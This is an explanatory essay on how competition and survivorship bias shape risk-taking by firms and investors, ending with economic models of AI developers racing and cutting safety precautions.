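Research laboratories offer a close parallel, because successful scientists train students who go on to run laboratories. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates this process. Laboratories that take risks are over-represented at both the very top and the very bottom of the rankings, but only those at the top place many students. Risk-taking can therefore spread even when it earns less credit on average than cautious research. According to the paper, it would be premature to treat this as definitive evidence that competition makes real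 science bolder.

Founders trained at a winning firm inherit its methods directly. Investors and managers have to infer from the outside what it did right, usually from a biased record.

### Learning from the survivors

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that a risky practice can appear to improve performance among surviving firms even if it is unrelated to performance among all the firms that started. This survivorship bias misleads people who try to learn from other firms, and business books and the press make it worse by concentrating on the most successful survivors.

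Suppose 1,000 firms spread their money over many projects and another 1,000 put everything into one. Performance in both groups follows a bell curve with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the diversified firms and 2 for the concentrated ones. Any firm that scores below −1 closes.

| | Diversified firms | Concentrated firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average performance of all firms | 0 | 0 |
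| Firms that survive | 841 | 691 |
| Average performance of survivors | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Firms that score above 2 | 23 | 159 |

Among the surviving firms, concentrated firms performed much better than the rest and made up 87% of those scoring above 2. Yet selection has reduced their share of the industry from 50% to 45%. If managers now copy the firms with the best results, imitation will increase risk-taking, which selection had been reducing.

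Denrell argued that the same bias makes unreliable and poorly informed practices look better than reliable and well-informed ones.

In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell got the idea during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders persisted after early failures and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell reasoned that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities, since a person who sticks with a bad idea and persuades others to pay for it will lose much more money than one who gives up.

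Denrell also told Krakovsky that better data wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even when people know as much about a failed firm as about a successful one, they tend to judge the same decision by its outcome, as Alchian observed in 1950. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

People seem to underestimate how common failure is. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a blog post, reports on a 2025 research paper of the same name that covered more than 30 areas of life, including restaurant closures and unfinished college degrees. Failure occurred about 61% of the time, but people estimated about 41% on average. The post is a second-hand summary, and the average covers very different activities, so it can't show how far investors misjudge the odds in any particular industry.

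*Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2020) found that participants in an experimental asset market took significantly more risk when they received information about others' success, and the increase was larger still when they could copy others directly. The market was modelled on internet platforms where traders can see how others have done and copy their trades. The participants were choosing investments and not running firms, but the experiment shows that visible success can change behaviour without anyone going out of business.

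### How firms can keep backing a losing project

In *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*, Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021) took the argument further by letting each imitator become an example for the next. Firms in their model decide one after another whether to try a project. Each looks at the earlier results it can see and goes ahead if it expects a profit. Successes are more likely to be visible than failures, and firms don't account for the results they can't see.

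Suppose the project rests on a technology that firms initially think is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, the project succeeds 60% of the time, and if it isn't, 40% of the time. A success earns 1.2 and a failure costs 1. The average result is a gain of 0.32 if the technology is sound and a loss of 0.12 if it isn't. With these numbers, a firm declines to try the project once it has seen three more failures than successes. A firm that declines produces no new result, so every later firm sees the same record and declines as well.

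If all results are visible, firms are certain to abandon an unsound project eventually, because its failures outnumber its successes by three to two. But if firms hear about every success and only half the failures, they will see about 40 successes and 30 failures out of 100 attempts. An observer who overlooks the missing firms will calculate a success rate of 57% and conclude that the project is sound, while a careful observer would treat silence about a firm as bad news and adjust for it.

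Hirshleifer and Plotkin proved that when this bias is strong enough, firms may never stop trying a project that loses money on average. Let *β* be the chance that firms see a success divided by the chance that they see a failure, and let *p* be the success rate of a sound project, which is also the failure rate of an unsound one. The mistake can last forever if

*β* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the example *p* is 0.6, so a boom can last forever only if *β* is more than 1.5. Otherwise it may still last a long time, but it will end. Hiding half the failures makes *β* 2. Hirshleifer and Plotkin's 2020 draft gives the chance that every firm tries the unsound project as 1 − (*p*/(*β*(1 − *p*)))^*k*, where *k* is the number of extra failures that would make a firm decline. With *k* = 3, the chance is 58% when half the failures are hidden and 88% when two-thirds are.

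The bias also makes firms less likely to abandon good projects. In this example, an unlucky start leads firms to abandon a sound project 30% of the time if all results are visible, but only 4% of the time if half the failures are hidden. Firms in the model ignore the value of their results to later firms, so without the bias they would try new projects less often than is best for society. Too much optimism can therefore cost firms money and still leave society better off, as Hirshleifer and Plotkin acknowledge.

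During a boom of this kind, every firm makes the same choice, so differences in survival can't change the mix of strategies. Whether the boom continues depends on what later firms conclude from earlier results. Imitation can therefore sustain risk-taking without any selection effect, although it depends on a selected set of evidence.

Hirshleifer and Plotkin expect the bias to be strongest for what they call moonshots, projects with a small chance of a very large payoff. If one start-up in a thousand becomes as large as Google, everybody hears about it and hardly anyone notices the other 999. The bias should be weaker for large and famous firms, whose failures also make the news. If an established company gave up on a huge self-driving-car programme, the failure might be as conspicuous as a success. On this reasoning, hidden failures are more likely to mislead people who found or fund AI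 start-ups than people judging the best-known developers.

The permanent boom also depends on the model's assumption that firms don't compete, so one firm's success doesn't reduce another's profits. This assumption doesn't hold in a winner-take-all contest. When firms compete, each new entrant lowers the profits that later ones can expect, and Hirshleifer and Plotkin note that a boom would then end as results got worse. Their model therefore better explains why too many firms might enter a race than why they would keep racing after years of poor returns.

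### Newcomers who look more innovative than they were

The bias can also affect one group of firms more than another. Fishman, Don-Yehiya and Schreiber (2017) showed in *Too big to succeed or too big to fail?* that the record of existing young firms can be misleading, because a large firm can survive a failure that would close a small one. People often cite that record to argue that small, young firms innovate better than large, old ones.

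In one model, some firms enter a market early and others late. Customers find it costly to search for a new supplier, so they stay with the first firm they buy from. Early entrants therefore keep their original customers and get a share of the new ones, while late entrants have only a share of the new ones. A cheaper way of making the product then becomes available, and each firm has a 50% chance of adopting it successfully, whatever its age or size. An early entrant that fails has enough customers to carry on with the old method, but a late entrant that fails can't cover its fixed costs and closes.

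If twenty firms entered early and twenty late, ten in each group would succeed on average. Afterwards the market would contain twenty early entrants, half of them innovators, and ten late entrants, all of them innovators. The late entrants would seem twice as good at innovation, although both groups had the same success rate.

Fishman and colleagues then let firms choose how much to spend on innovation. Early entrants spend more because they can spread the cost over more customers, so they succeed more often than newcomers. But among the surviving firms, newcomers still appear to succeed more often, because every newcomer that failed has left the market.

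The early entrants' size protects them only if the innovation is modest. If the new method let successful firms charge less than everyone else's costs, early entrants that failed to adopt it might have to close too, and the comparison between survivors would be less misleading. The model also assumes that new customers pick a supplier at random. Where customers mostly choose a few well-known firms, a newcomer may need a clearly better product to enter at all, so weaker innovators would be missing from the data for a different reason, namely that they never entered the market.

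## What repeated gambles do to the survivors

Real firms carry losses from one round into the next, unlike the firms in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests, where every generation starts afresh. This is the best argument for caution. A company that stakes everything on one product and wins will soon face the same choice about the next. If it keeps gambling, it will eventually suffer a loss it can't survive, so the firms left after a long competition should be mostly cautious ones.

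Suppose a gamble carries a 10% chance of ruin each time. The chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.9^*n*, so of 1,000 firms that gamble in every round, about 590 are left after five rounds, 122 after twenty and 5 after fifty. If the industry also starts with 1,000 firms that never risk ruin, gamblers fall from half of the industry to about 11% after twenty rounds. A larger reward for winning doesn't change these numbers, because a ruined firm can't collect it.

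The arithmetic is right, but it counts firms and ignores how big they are.

### A few giants among many shrunken firms

Now suppose that a gamble never closes a firm outright. In each round, a risky firm grows by 80% or shrinks by 50% with equal probability, while a safe firm grows by 3%. All firms start at size 1.

| After 20 rounds | Risky firms | Safe firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 16.4 | 1.8 |
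| Median size | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Share smaller than at the start | 59% | 0% |
| Share larger than 1.8 | 25% | 0% |
| Share more than 200 times their starting size | 2% | 0% |

The average and the median differ so much because each gamble multiplies a firm's size. A win followed by a loss leaves a firm at 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 of its earlier size, so a firm with ten wins and ten losses ends at 0.9^10, or about 0.35, times its starting size. A firm with fifteen wins and five losses ends at about 211 times its starting size. The 2% of risky firms that do at least this well make up roughly three-quarters of all risky firms' combined size.

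If 1,000 firms gamble and 1,000 play safe, about 750 of the gamblers end up smaller than every safe firm and would have done better by playing safe. But the 250 or so largest firms in the industry are all gamblers.

More rounds weaken this result. To stay ahead of a safe firm, a risky firm has to win more than about 56% of its rounds, and few are that lucky for long. About 25% of risky firms are ahead after 20 rounds, 10% after 100, and 2 in 100,000 after 1,000. The average size of the risky firms still grows by 15% a round in theory, but after 1,000 rounds that average depends on winning streaks so unlikely that no real industry would contain one.

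So the objection holds if the contest is long enough, but twenty rounds may be too few. A firm that bets its future once every two years would take forty years to play that many.

### Average growth and typical growth

A firm's typical growth depends on the average logarithm of its growth factor, not the average of the factor itself. For the risky firm, this average is ½ ln 1.8 + ½ ln 0.5 = −0.053, so the firm typically shrinks by about 5% a round. For the safe firm, it is ln 1.03 = 0.030, so the firm grows by 3% a round.

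In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) credit the mathematician Leo Breiman with showing in 1961 that investors are most likely to survive in the long run if they maximise their expected log return rather than their expected return. In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, Sinn (2003) offers a proof of a similar result for biological populations. Relative to a population that maximises the expected logarithm, one that makes risky decisions by any other standard will almost certainly dwindle to nothing.

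By this standard, a firm can do better by gambling some of its capital than by gambling none. Suppose a firm gambles 30% of its capital each round and keeps the rest in the safe business. It grows by about 26% after a win and shrinks by about 13% after a loss, so its typical growth is 4.8% a round. After twenty rounds, the median such firm has reached 2.6 times its starting size, compared with 1.8 times for the safe firm and 0.35 times for the firm that gambles everything. Over many rounds, selection therefore works against both firms that bet too much and firms that never bet. But some bets can't be divided, and a company that needs most of its capital to build one factory has to bet that much or nothing.

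Economists have disagreed about whether a few lucky gamblers can keep gamblers as a group from dying out. In 1991 De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that they can. They studied overconfident investors, who underestimate risk and so take too much of it, which earns them a higher average return. Each of these investors is likely to do badly, but the economists argued that a small fraction gets rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth.

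Blume and Easley rejected this argument as a misuse of the law of large numbers. If there are infinitely many investors, some are always lucky enough to keep the group's average up, however many rounds they play. But with a fixed, finite number of investors, each overconfident investor's share eventually shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, so the group's share does too. Blume and Easley consider only the second calculation relevant because real economies have a finite number of investors.

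Safe firms do overtake the gamblers in the very long run, but real contests don't last forever. In the example with 1,000 firms of each kind, the gamblers hold roughly nine-tenths of the industry's total size after 20 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, there is about a 2% chance that even one of them is ahead of a safe firm. Both sides of the dispute are describing the same industry at different times, and the more gamblers there are, the longer it takes for safe firms to overtake them all.

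### Which investors gain wealth

The *market selection hypothesis* is the idea that competition moves resources towards people who decide rationally. Milton Friedman used it in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that firms that happen to behave as profit maximisers grow while the rest lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had calculated correctly.

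Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who gave the hypothesis its name, tested it on investors. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time. One investor knows this and another believes the figure is 80%. In each round, both split their savings between a claim that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't, in proportion to their beliefs. The ratio of the better-informed investor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.75 (0.6/0.8) each time the event happens and by 2 (0.4/0.2) each time it doesn't. If they start with equal wealth and the event happens twelve times in twenty rounds, the better-informed investor ends with about eight times as much as the other.

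In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley studied investors who follow fixed rules for saving and for dividing their savings. They explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that wealth moves to whichever rule gives the fastest expected growth in wealth share. An investor who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides the money according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. Rational investors can disappear, because one with correct beliefs may prefer a portfolio that grows more slowly and may then lose out to someone whose rule isn't rational by any standard.

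Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, considered investors who plan their saving and consumption over an unlimited future. They assumed complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on every possible outcome. In such markets survival depends only on how accurate investors' beliefs are and how patient they are. The survey of 2008 gives a *survival index* for the simplest case, in which the same probabilities apply in every round:

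log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

Here *β* measures patience (an investor with a *β* of 0.9 values consumption in the next round at 90% of consumption now), *p* is the true probability of each outcome, *q* is the investor's estimate, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum is zero for the investor who knows the true probability of 60% and about 0.105 for the one who believes it is 80%. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. Patience can make up for the mistake. With a *β* of 0.99, the mistaken investor would outlast the better-informed one if the latter had a *β* of 0.89.

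An investor's attitude to risk doesn't appear in the index. If markets are complete and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, bold and timid investors with the same beliefs and the same patience have the same index. This is a substantial result against the idea that competition must favour either kind. (One theorem in the 2006 paper, on when an investor's share falls to zero, turned out to be wrong. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a counterexample. The calculation with two investors doesn't depend on it.)

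But the result is a poor guide to firms that develop new technology, because their markets are far from complete. A drug company, for example, can't buy insurance against a rival's molecule working better. Blume and Easley found that the hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets, and that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives.

In one constructed example, a mistaken optimist drives out an investor who is right. The two can buy only one asset, which doubles their money. One investor knows this, while the other believes the asset triples their money. The optimist saves more because saving seems more rewarding, and the better-informed investor has no way to bet against the mistake. The better-informed investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 3% by the tenth round. The optimist wins by reinvesting more, without taking a larger gamble. Founders who overrate their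 company's prospects and therefore put all their money back into it might outgrow better-informed rivals in the same way.

According to Blume and Easley, an investor with less accurate beliefs can come to own nearly everything if the economy's total resources keep growing fast enough and the investor's utility function has the right shape. They warn against taking this as evidence that risk-lovers win out, because the same calculation works in an economy with no uncertainty, where the utility function determines only how willing people are to consume less now and more later.

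### Firms that fail because they pay out too much

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) challenges Friedman more directly. In its model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average. The firm adds earnings to its capital, pays some of the capital out to its owners, and fails if the capital reaches zero. A profit-maximising firm is one that maximises the expected value of all its future payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

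Such a firm picks a ceiling for its capital and pays out everything above it. Each extra unit of capital gives the firm less protection against a run of losses than the one before, so at some point the owners gain more by taking a pound out than by leaving it in. Each time the firm's capital reaches the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it down to zero before it gets back. If the firm keeps returning to the ceiling, one of these runs will eventually ruin it. Dutta and Radner proved that every profit-maximising firm fails, and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

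A firm that keeps more of its earnings can last forever. If it earns *m* a year on average, pays out a fixed *w* a year and starts with capital *y*, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*v*),

where *v* is the variance of a year's earnings and *w* is less than *m*. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average with a standard deviation of 20, and starts with capital of 100. If it pays out 5 a year, it has a 92% chance of surviving forever. If it pays out all 10, it has none.

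Dutta and Radner showed that investors will still fund firms that hold money back, provided that some firms are more productive than others. Investors demand the going rate of return, and an unusually productive firm can pay that rate and still keep some of its surplus. New firms also arrive in every period, and some of them will never fail, so the number of firms that never fail keeps rising. The number of profit maximisers levels off as failures balance arrivals. In the long run, nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profit.

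Immortal firms can take more than a century to outnumber profit maximisers. If one immortal firm and ten profit maximisers start up each year, and a profit maximiser lasts fifteen years on average, the number of profit maximisers in business will level off at about 150. After a century, there will be only 100 immortal firms.

Dutta and Radner's result does not support the idea that competition rewards gambling. In their model, profit maximisers fail even when there is only one possible project and they have no choice about risk. When they do have a choice, they take less risk as their capital runs down. Close to ruin, they choose the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, exactly as a firm that cared only about survival would. They take the most risk when they are richest, near the ceiling. A laggard in a winner-take-all race does the opposite, gambling because it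 has little left to lose. Dutta and Radner's firms have no race to win, and their owners lose all future payouts if the firm fails.

In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, two firms take the same risks but pay out different amounts. The owner of one firm copies the profit maximiser's projects and also pays investors the return they require, but takes no money out personally. When the profit maximiser fails, the owner's firm may still have capital left, and it may then last forever.

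If anything, caution helps a firm survive in this model. In the numerical example, doubling the standard deviation from 20 to 40 cuts the firm's chance of surviving forever from 92% to 46%, if its average earnings and payouts stay the same. But the model leaves out competition for customers, so it can't show how a prize for the leading firm would change the result. Dutta and Radner reported preliminary work suggesting that product competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximisers.

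### Long survival as evidence of skill

In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found conditions under which the firms that survive a long contest are not the most capable. Outside those conditions, the survivors could still be the most capable firms, whatever risks they took.

One simulation models an industry of fifty firms. Half the firms entering it are skilled, and skill adds 1 point to a firm's performance. The rest of a firm's performance is luck, which it draws once, on entry, and keeps. In each period the worst-performing 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. If luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. But if luck has a "long tail", so that extreme good luck is rare but not vanishingly rare, the share rises at first and then falls back towards one half.

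A direct calculation from their model shows why. As weak firms close, the score a firm needs to survive rises. Suppose it reaches 10. A skilled firm then needs luck above 9, and an unskilled one needs luck above 10. With the long-tailed distribution in their simulation, the chances are 3.5% and 3.2%, so the survivors are split almost evenly between the two kinds. When the required score was only 1, two-thirds of the survivors were skilled. The tail of a bell curve falls much faster, so at a required score of 3, the chances are 2.3% for a skilled firm and 0.13% for an unskilled one, and 94% of the survivors are skilled.

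Luck must also persist for the share of skilled firms to fall. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share always rises, because each period tests them afresh. Persistent luck is plausible where an early accident, such as a first big customer, has lasting effects. Denrell and colleagues also tried a version in which luck accumulates from period to period, and the share of skilled firms still fell eventually if enough firms closed in each period.

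The paper shows that people looking for good practice may learn more from firms that have survived a moderate number of rounds than from the oldest survivors. In its model, skill is unrelated to risk-taking because every firm draws its luck from the same distribution, so the paper provides no evidence that gamblers replace skilled firms.

Denrell and colleagues also review research that does connect selection with risk, in which selection works against firms with variable performance. Firms that keep adjusting their methods may do better on average in the long run, but their results vary more in the meantime, so they're more likely to close before the adjustments pay off.

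### Gambles that can't sink the firm

Two gambles can have the same average return and the same variance but differ greatly in how often they destroy a firm. Suppose project A shrinks a firm by 10% nine times out of ten and grows it by 190% one time in ten. Project B grows the firm by 30% nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it produces a loss of 170%, which is more than the firm has. Both projects have an average return of 10% and the same variance.

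After twenty rounds, all the firms that chose A are still in business, but only 12% of those that chose B are. The median size of the A firms is about 1.3. B has more *downside risk*, meaning that more of its variability comes from very bad results.

Managers say that success requires risk, yet in standard models, learning and selection work against risky choices in the long run. *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk* (Jaspersen and Peter, 2017) examines this conflict by simulating competition between agents whose projects have payoff distributions of different shapes. Competitive selection produced strong aversion to downside risk, but projects with low downside risk became common even when their total risk was much higher than that of the alternatives. Survivors of a long contest may therefore have taken a lot of risk, provided that they limited their losses.

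Evolutionary theory gives another reason to expect this pattern. *The Evolution of Attitudes to Risk* (1996) models males whose wealth brings them more offspring, both directly and by attracting more mates. Attracting mates depends on having more wealth than others, which encourages gambling. If the males accept any fair bets, they accept those with small losses and large gains.

A count of firms again leaves out their size, though. Each surviving firm that chose project B has grown by 30% twenty times in a row and is now 190 times its original size. These firms are a small minority, but they are far larger than most of the firms that chose A.

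### What decides whether gamblers last

Four conditions largely determine whether caution or gambling prevails. One is the number of rounds relative to the number of firms. If there are few rounds and many firms, some gamblers will be lucky in every round and will lead the industry, but none will if there are many rounds and few firms.

An early win can also end the contest before later losses shrink the winner. In the example of firms that grow by 80% or shrink by 50%, suppose the first firm to reach ten times its starting size takes the whole market. A risky firm can get there by winning four rounds in a row, which happens one time in sixteen. Out of 100 risky firms, about six would do so, ending the contest after four rounds. A safe firm growing at 3% would need 78 rounds. By contrast, *The great industry gamble* models a survival contest that never ends, where new rivals keep arriving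 and no position is ever secure. Its predictions match findings from industries such as banking, where firms give up some profit to reduce their risk of failure.

If the contest continues, whether winners stay ahead depends largely on whether they can stop gambling. Suppose risky firms switch to the safe business as soon as they reach ten times their starting size. If firms can stay in business however far they shrink, roughly half eventually reach that size, most of them early enough to stay ahead of the safe firms for good. If they make the same initial gambles but never switch, almost none are ahead after 1,000 rounds. However, a firm may be unable to stop gambling if the next generation of products puts its lead at risk again.

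A ruined firm can survive if investors put in new capital. With a 10% chance of ruin per round, 12% of firms survive twenty rounds when nobody rescues them. If investors refinance half of the ruined firms each time, 36% survive, and if they refinance nine out of ten, 82% do. In Dutta and Radner's model, a profit-maximising firm can survive indefinitely only if investors rescue it an unlimited number of times. If each rescue costs more than the last, the firm's owners will eventually prefer to close it. Until then, refinancing weakens the selection against gamblers, so the number who survive in any industry, including frontier AI, depends partly on access to capital.

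## When the loss falls on others

The firms in the last few examples paid for their own losses. Real firms often pay for only part of the losses they cause, because the law limits what owners can lose and because some of the harm falls on people the firm never compensates.

Suppose a firm worth 10 must choose between a sure gain of 2 and a gamble with a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 40. The gamble loses 5 on average. But the owners have limited liability, so they can lose only 10. On average they gain 4 from the gamble (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), which is more than the sure gain of 2. If the gamble fails, lenders or injured strangers bear the other 30, so their average loss is 9 (0.3 × 30).

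| Firm's worth | Owners' expected gain from the gamble | Other people's expected loss | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9 | Gamble |
| 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Gamble |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | Sure gain |
| 40 | −5 | 0 | Sure gain |

The owners gamble if the firm is worth less than about 17, even with no rival to beat. A prize for the leader would give them another reason to gamble.

The firms in Dutta and Radner's model did the opposite and took the least risk when they were nearly ruined. But those firms lost money a little at a time and closed when it ran out, so they never left anyone else with a large unpaid loss.

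Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the problem in 1976 for firms that have borrowed money. The owners keep the gains from a risky project, while lenders share the losses. Lenders can charge more interest or restrict what the firm does with the loan, but people who never dealt with the firm can't protect themselves this way and have to rely on courts or regulation.

### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

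Lawyers call a person or firm "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

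Suppose a precaution costs 1 and cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%. The accident would do 100 of harm, so the precaution prevents 3 of expected harm and is worth taking. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any accident it causes. But if the firm is worth only 25, the precaution reduces its expected payment by only 0.75 (3% of 25), which is less than the precaution costs, so the firm doesn't take it.

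Under a *negligence* rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing. The same precaution then saves the firm its whole expected payment of 1.25 (5% of 25), so it takes the precaution. Shavell proved that firms start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under this rule, although the poorest firms still don't. To apply the rule, courts must know what proper care is, which may be hard with a new technology.

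Insurance is only a partial remedy. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards insuring $70,000 that they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, people who care only about their average wealth buy no cover, and cautious people buy it only if they are rich enough. If insurers can't see how careful their customers are, cover may also make those customers less careful.

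A government can instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) found that this reduces poor firms' tendency to take up dangerous activities too often, but it can also exclude some firms whose activity would have been worth the risk. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* reports earlier findings that, under some conditions, judgment-proof firms take too many precautions rather than too few. It argues that this can't happen when precautions reduce only the size of the harm and not its probability.

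How much of a loss falls on others depends on the firm's wealth compared with the harm it does. A large technology company could pay for many accidents that would bankrupt a start-up. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed much of the world's population, and the courts that would order it to pay might not survive.

### Why selection doesn't reward care

Selection can sometimes make dangerous behaviour less common even when the courts can't. Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful and half are careless. Each year, a careful firm has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 5% chance. If a disaster closes only the firm that caused it, 82% of the careful firms and 36% of the careless ones are left after twenty years, and the careful firms' share of the industry has risen from half to about 70%.

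Now suppose that a disaster at any firm closes every firm. With one careful firm and one careless firm, there is a 29% chance that neither causes a disaster in twenty years and both survive; otherwise, both close. The careful firm makes the industry safer, but its careless rival benefits just as much, so care gives it no advantage over that rival.

If carelessness also helps a firm grow, selection favours it. Suppose a careless firm and a careful one start at the same size, and the careless firm grows by 10% a year while the careful one grows by 5%. After twenty years without a disaster, the careless firm makes up 72% of the industry. A disaster would have ended the whole industry, so in any industry that still exists, the careless firm has not been penalised for the risk it took.

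Selection could favor care if it acted on whole industries. If many countries had separate industries, and a disaster destroyed only the industry of the country where it happened, careful industries would become more common. A worldwide disaster would destroy careful and careless industries alike, so selection could not favor the careful ones.

Many accidents fall between these extremes. A serious but limited failure might drive customers away from the firm responsible and so help its careful rivals. But if governments responded by restricting every firm equally, the careful ones would gain nothing. Evidence about how firms fare after ordinary accidents therefore can't show whether competition would discourage them from risking a catastrophe.

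### What a clean record proves

If an industry has a 5% chance of disaster each year, it has a 77% chance of getting through five years without one. Someone who saw only five years without a disaster might well decide that critics had exaggerated the risk.

Suppose an observer initially considers a yearly risk of 5% and one of 0.5% equally likely. Five years without an incident lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 44%, and lowering it to 10% would take almost fifty such years. Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. An AI developer's products change from year to year, so the record of weak models may be poor evidence about the risk from strong ones.

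Survivorship bias is extreme when a disaster would kill everyone, because any observer will find no such disaster in the record, however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about whether such an observer can learn anything from the record.

### Racing by skimping on safety

Several economists and philosophers have modelled AI development as a race in which taking more care slows a team down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early example. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

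A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

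*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as teams join the race, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own AI failing.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
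|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about capabilities made the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the best team needs to cut safety only enough to stop the second-best from overtaking it, so it takes more risk when its lead is smaller. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak.

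For the same reason, adding teams can make this version of the race safer. If *μ* is 10 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak team rarely beats four others.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), models a race between two contestants in which luck also affects who wins. Contestants who learn each other's capabilities may then see that they are too far apart for it to be worth competing so hard, and public information is often safer than private information. Ignorance can also encourage haste. According to the draft, the American government pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, although some of its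 physicists feared a test might ignite the atmosphere.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI is dangerous too, overall safety depends on both contestants' efforts, and each is tempted to leave the work to the other. The loser is also likely to be the less capable contestant, which takes fewer safety precautions.

In all three of Armstrong and colleagues' cases, the most capable team wins. The incentive to win makes teams less careful, but the race doesn't select for carelessness among equally capable teams, because they all choose the same level of safety.

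### Why firms might agree to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how companies might avoid such a race. Customers, courts and regulators usually give firms reasons to make safe products, but Askell and colleagues thought these reasons were weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and a faulty product may injure people who never bought it. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians in danger as well as drivers.

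The companies may all prefer everyone to be careful, yet each may hesitate to be careful alone. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation easier. It helps if firms trust each other, gain a lot if all are careful, and lose a lot if none are. It also helps if a careful firm loses little when a rival cheats and the rival gains little by cheating.

An invented example shows how these work together. Two developers each earn 6 if both are careful and 3 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 1. Each developer therefore earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. The table changes one payoff at a time and keeps each change in the cases that follow.

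| Change to the payoffs | How sure a developer must be that its rival will be careful |
|---|---|
| None | No level of trust is enough |
| A firm that rushes alone earns 5 instead of 8 | More than 67% |
| A firm that is careful alone earns 2 instead of 1 | More than 50% |
| Two firms that both rush earn 2.5 each instead of 3 | More than 33% |
| Two careful firms earn 7 each instead of 6 | More than 20% |

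Trust between companies doesn't help here until there is less advantage in being the only one to rush. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open themselves to more oversight, and reward those that follow safety standards.

They acknowledge that being first in AI may bring little or no lasting advantage, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible, to analyse a kind of worst case.

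### Racing towards something nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger fraction of those resources on speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

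Wioletta Dziuda explained this last result to UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

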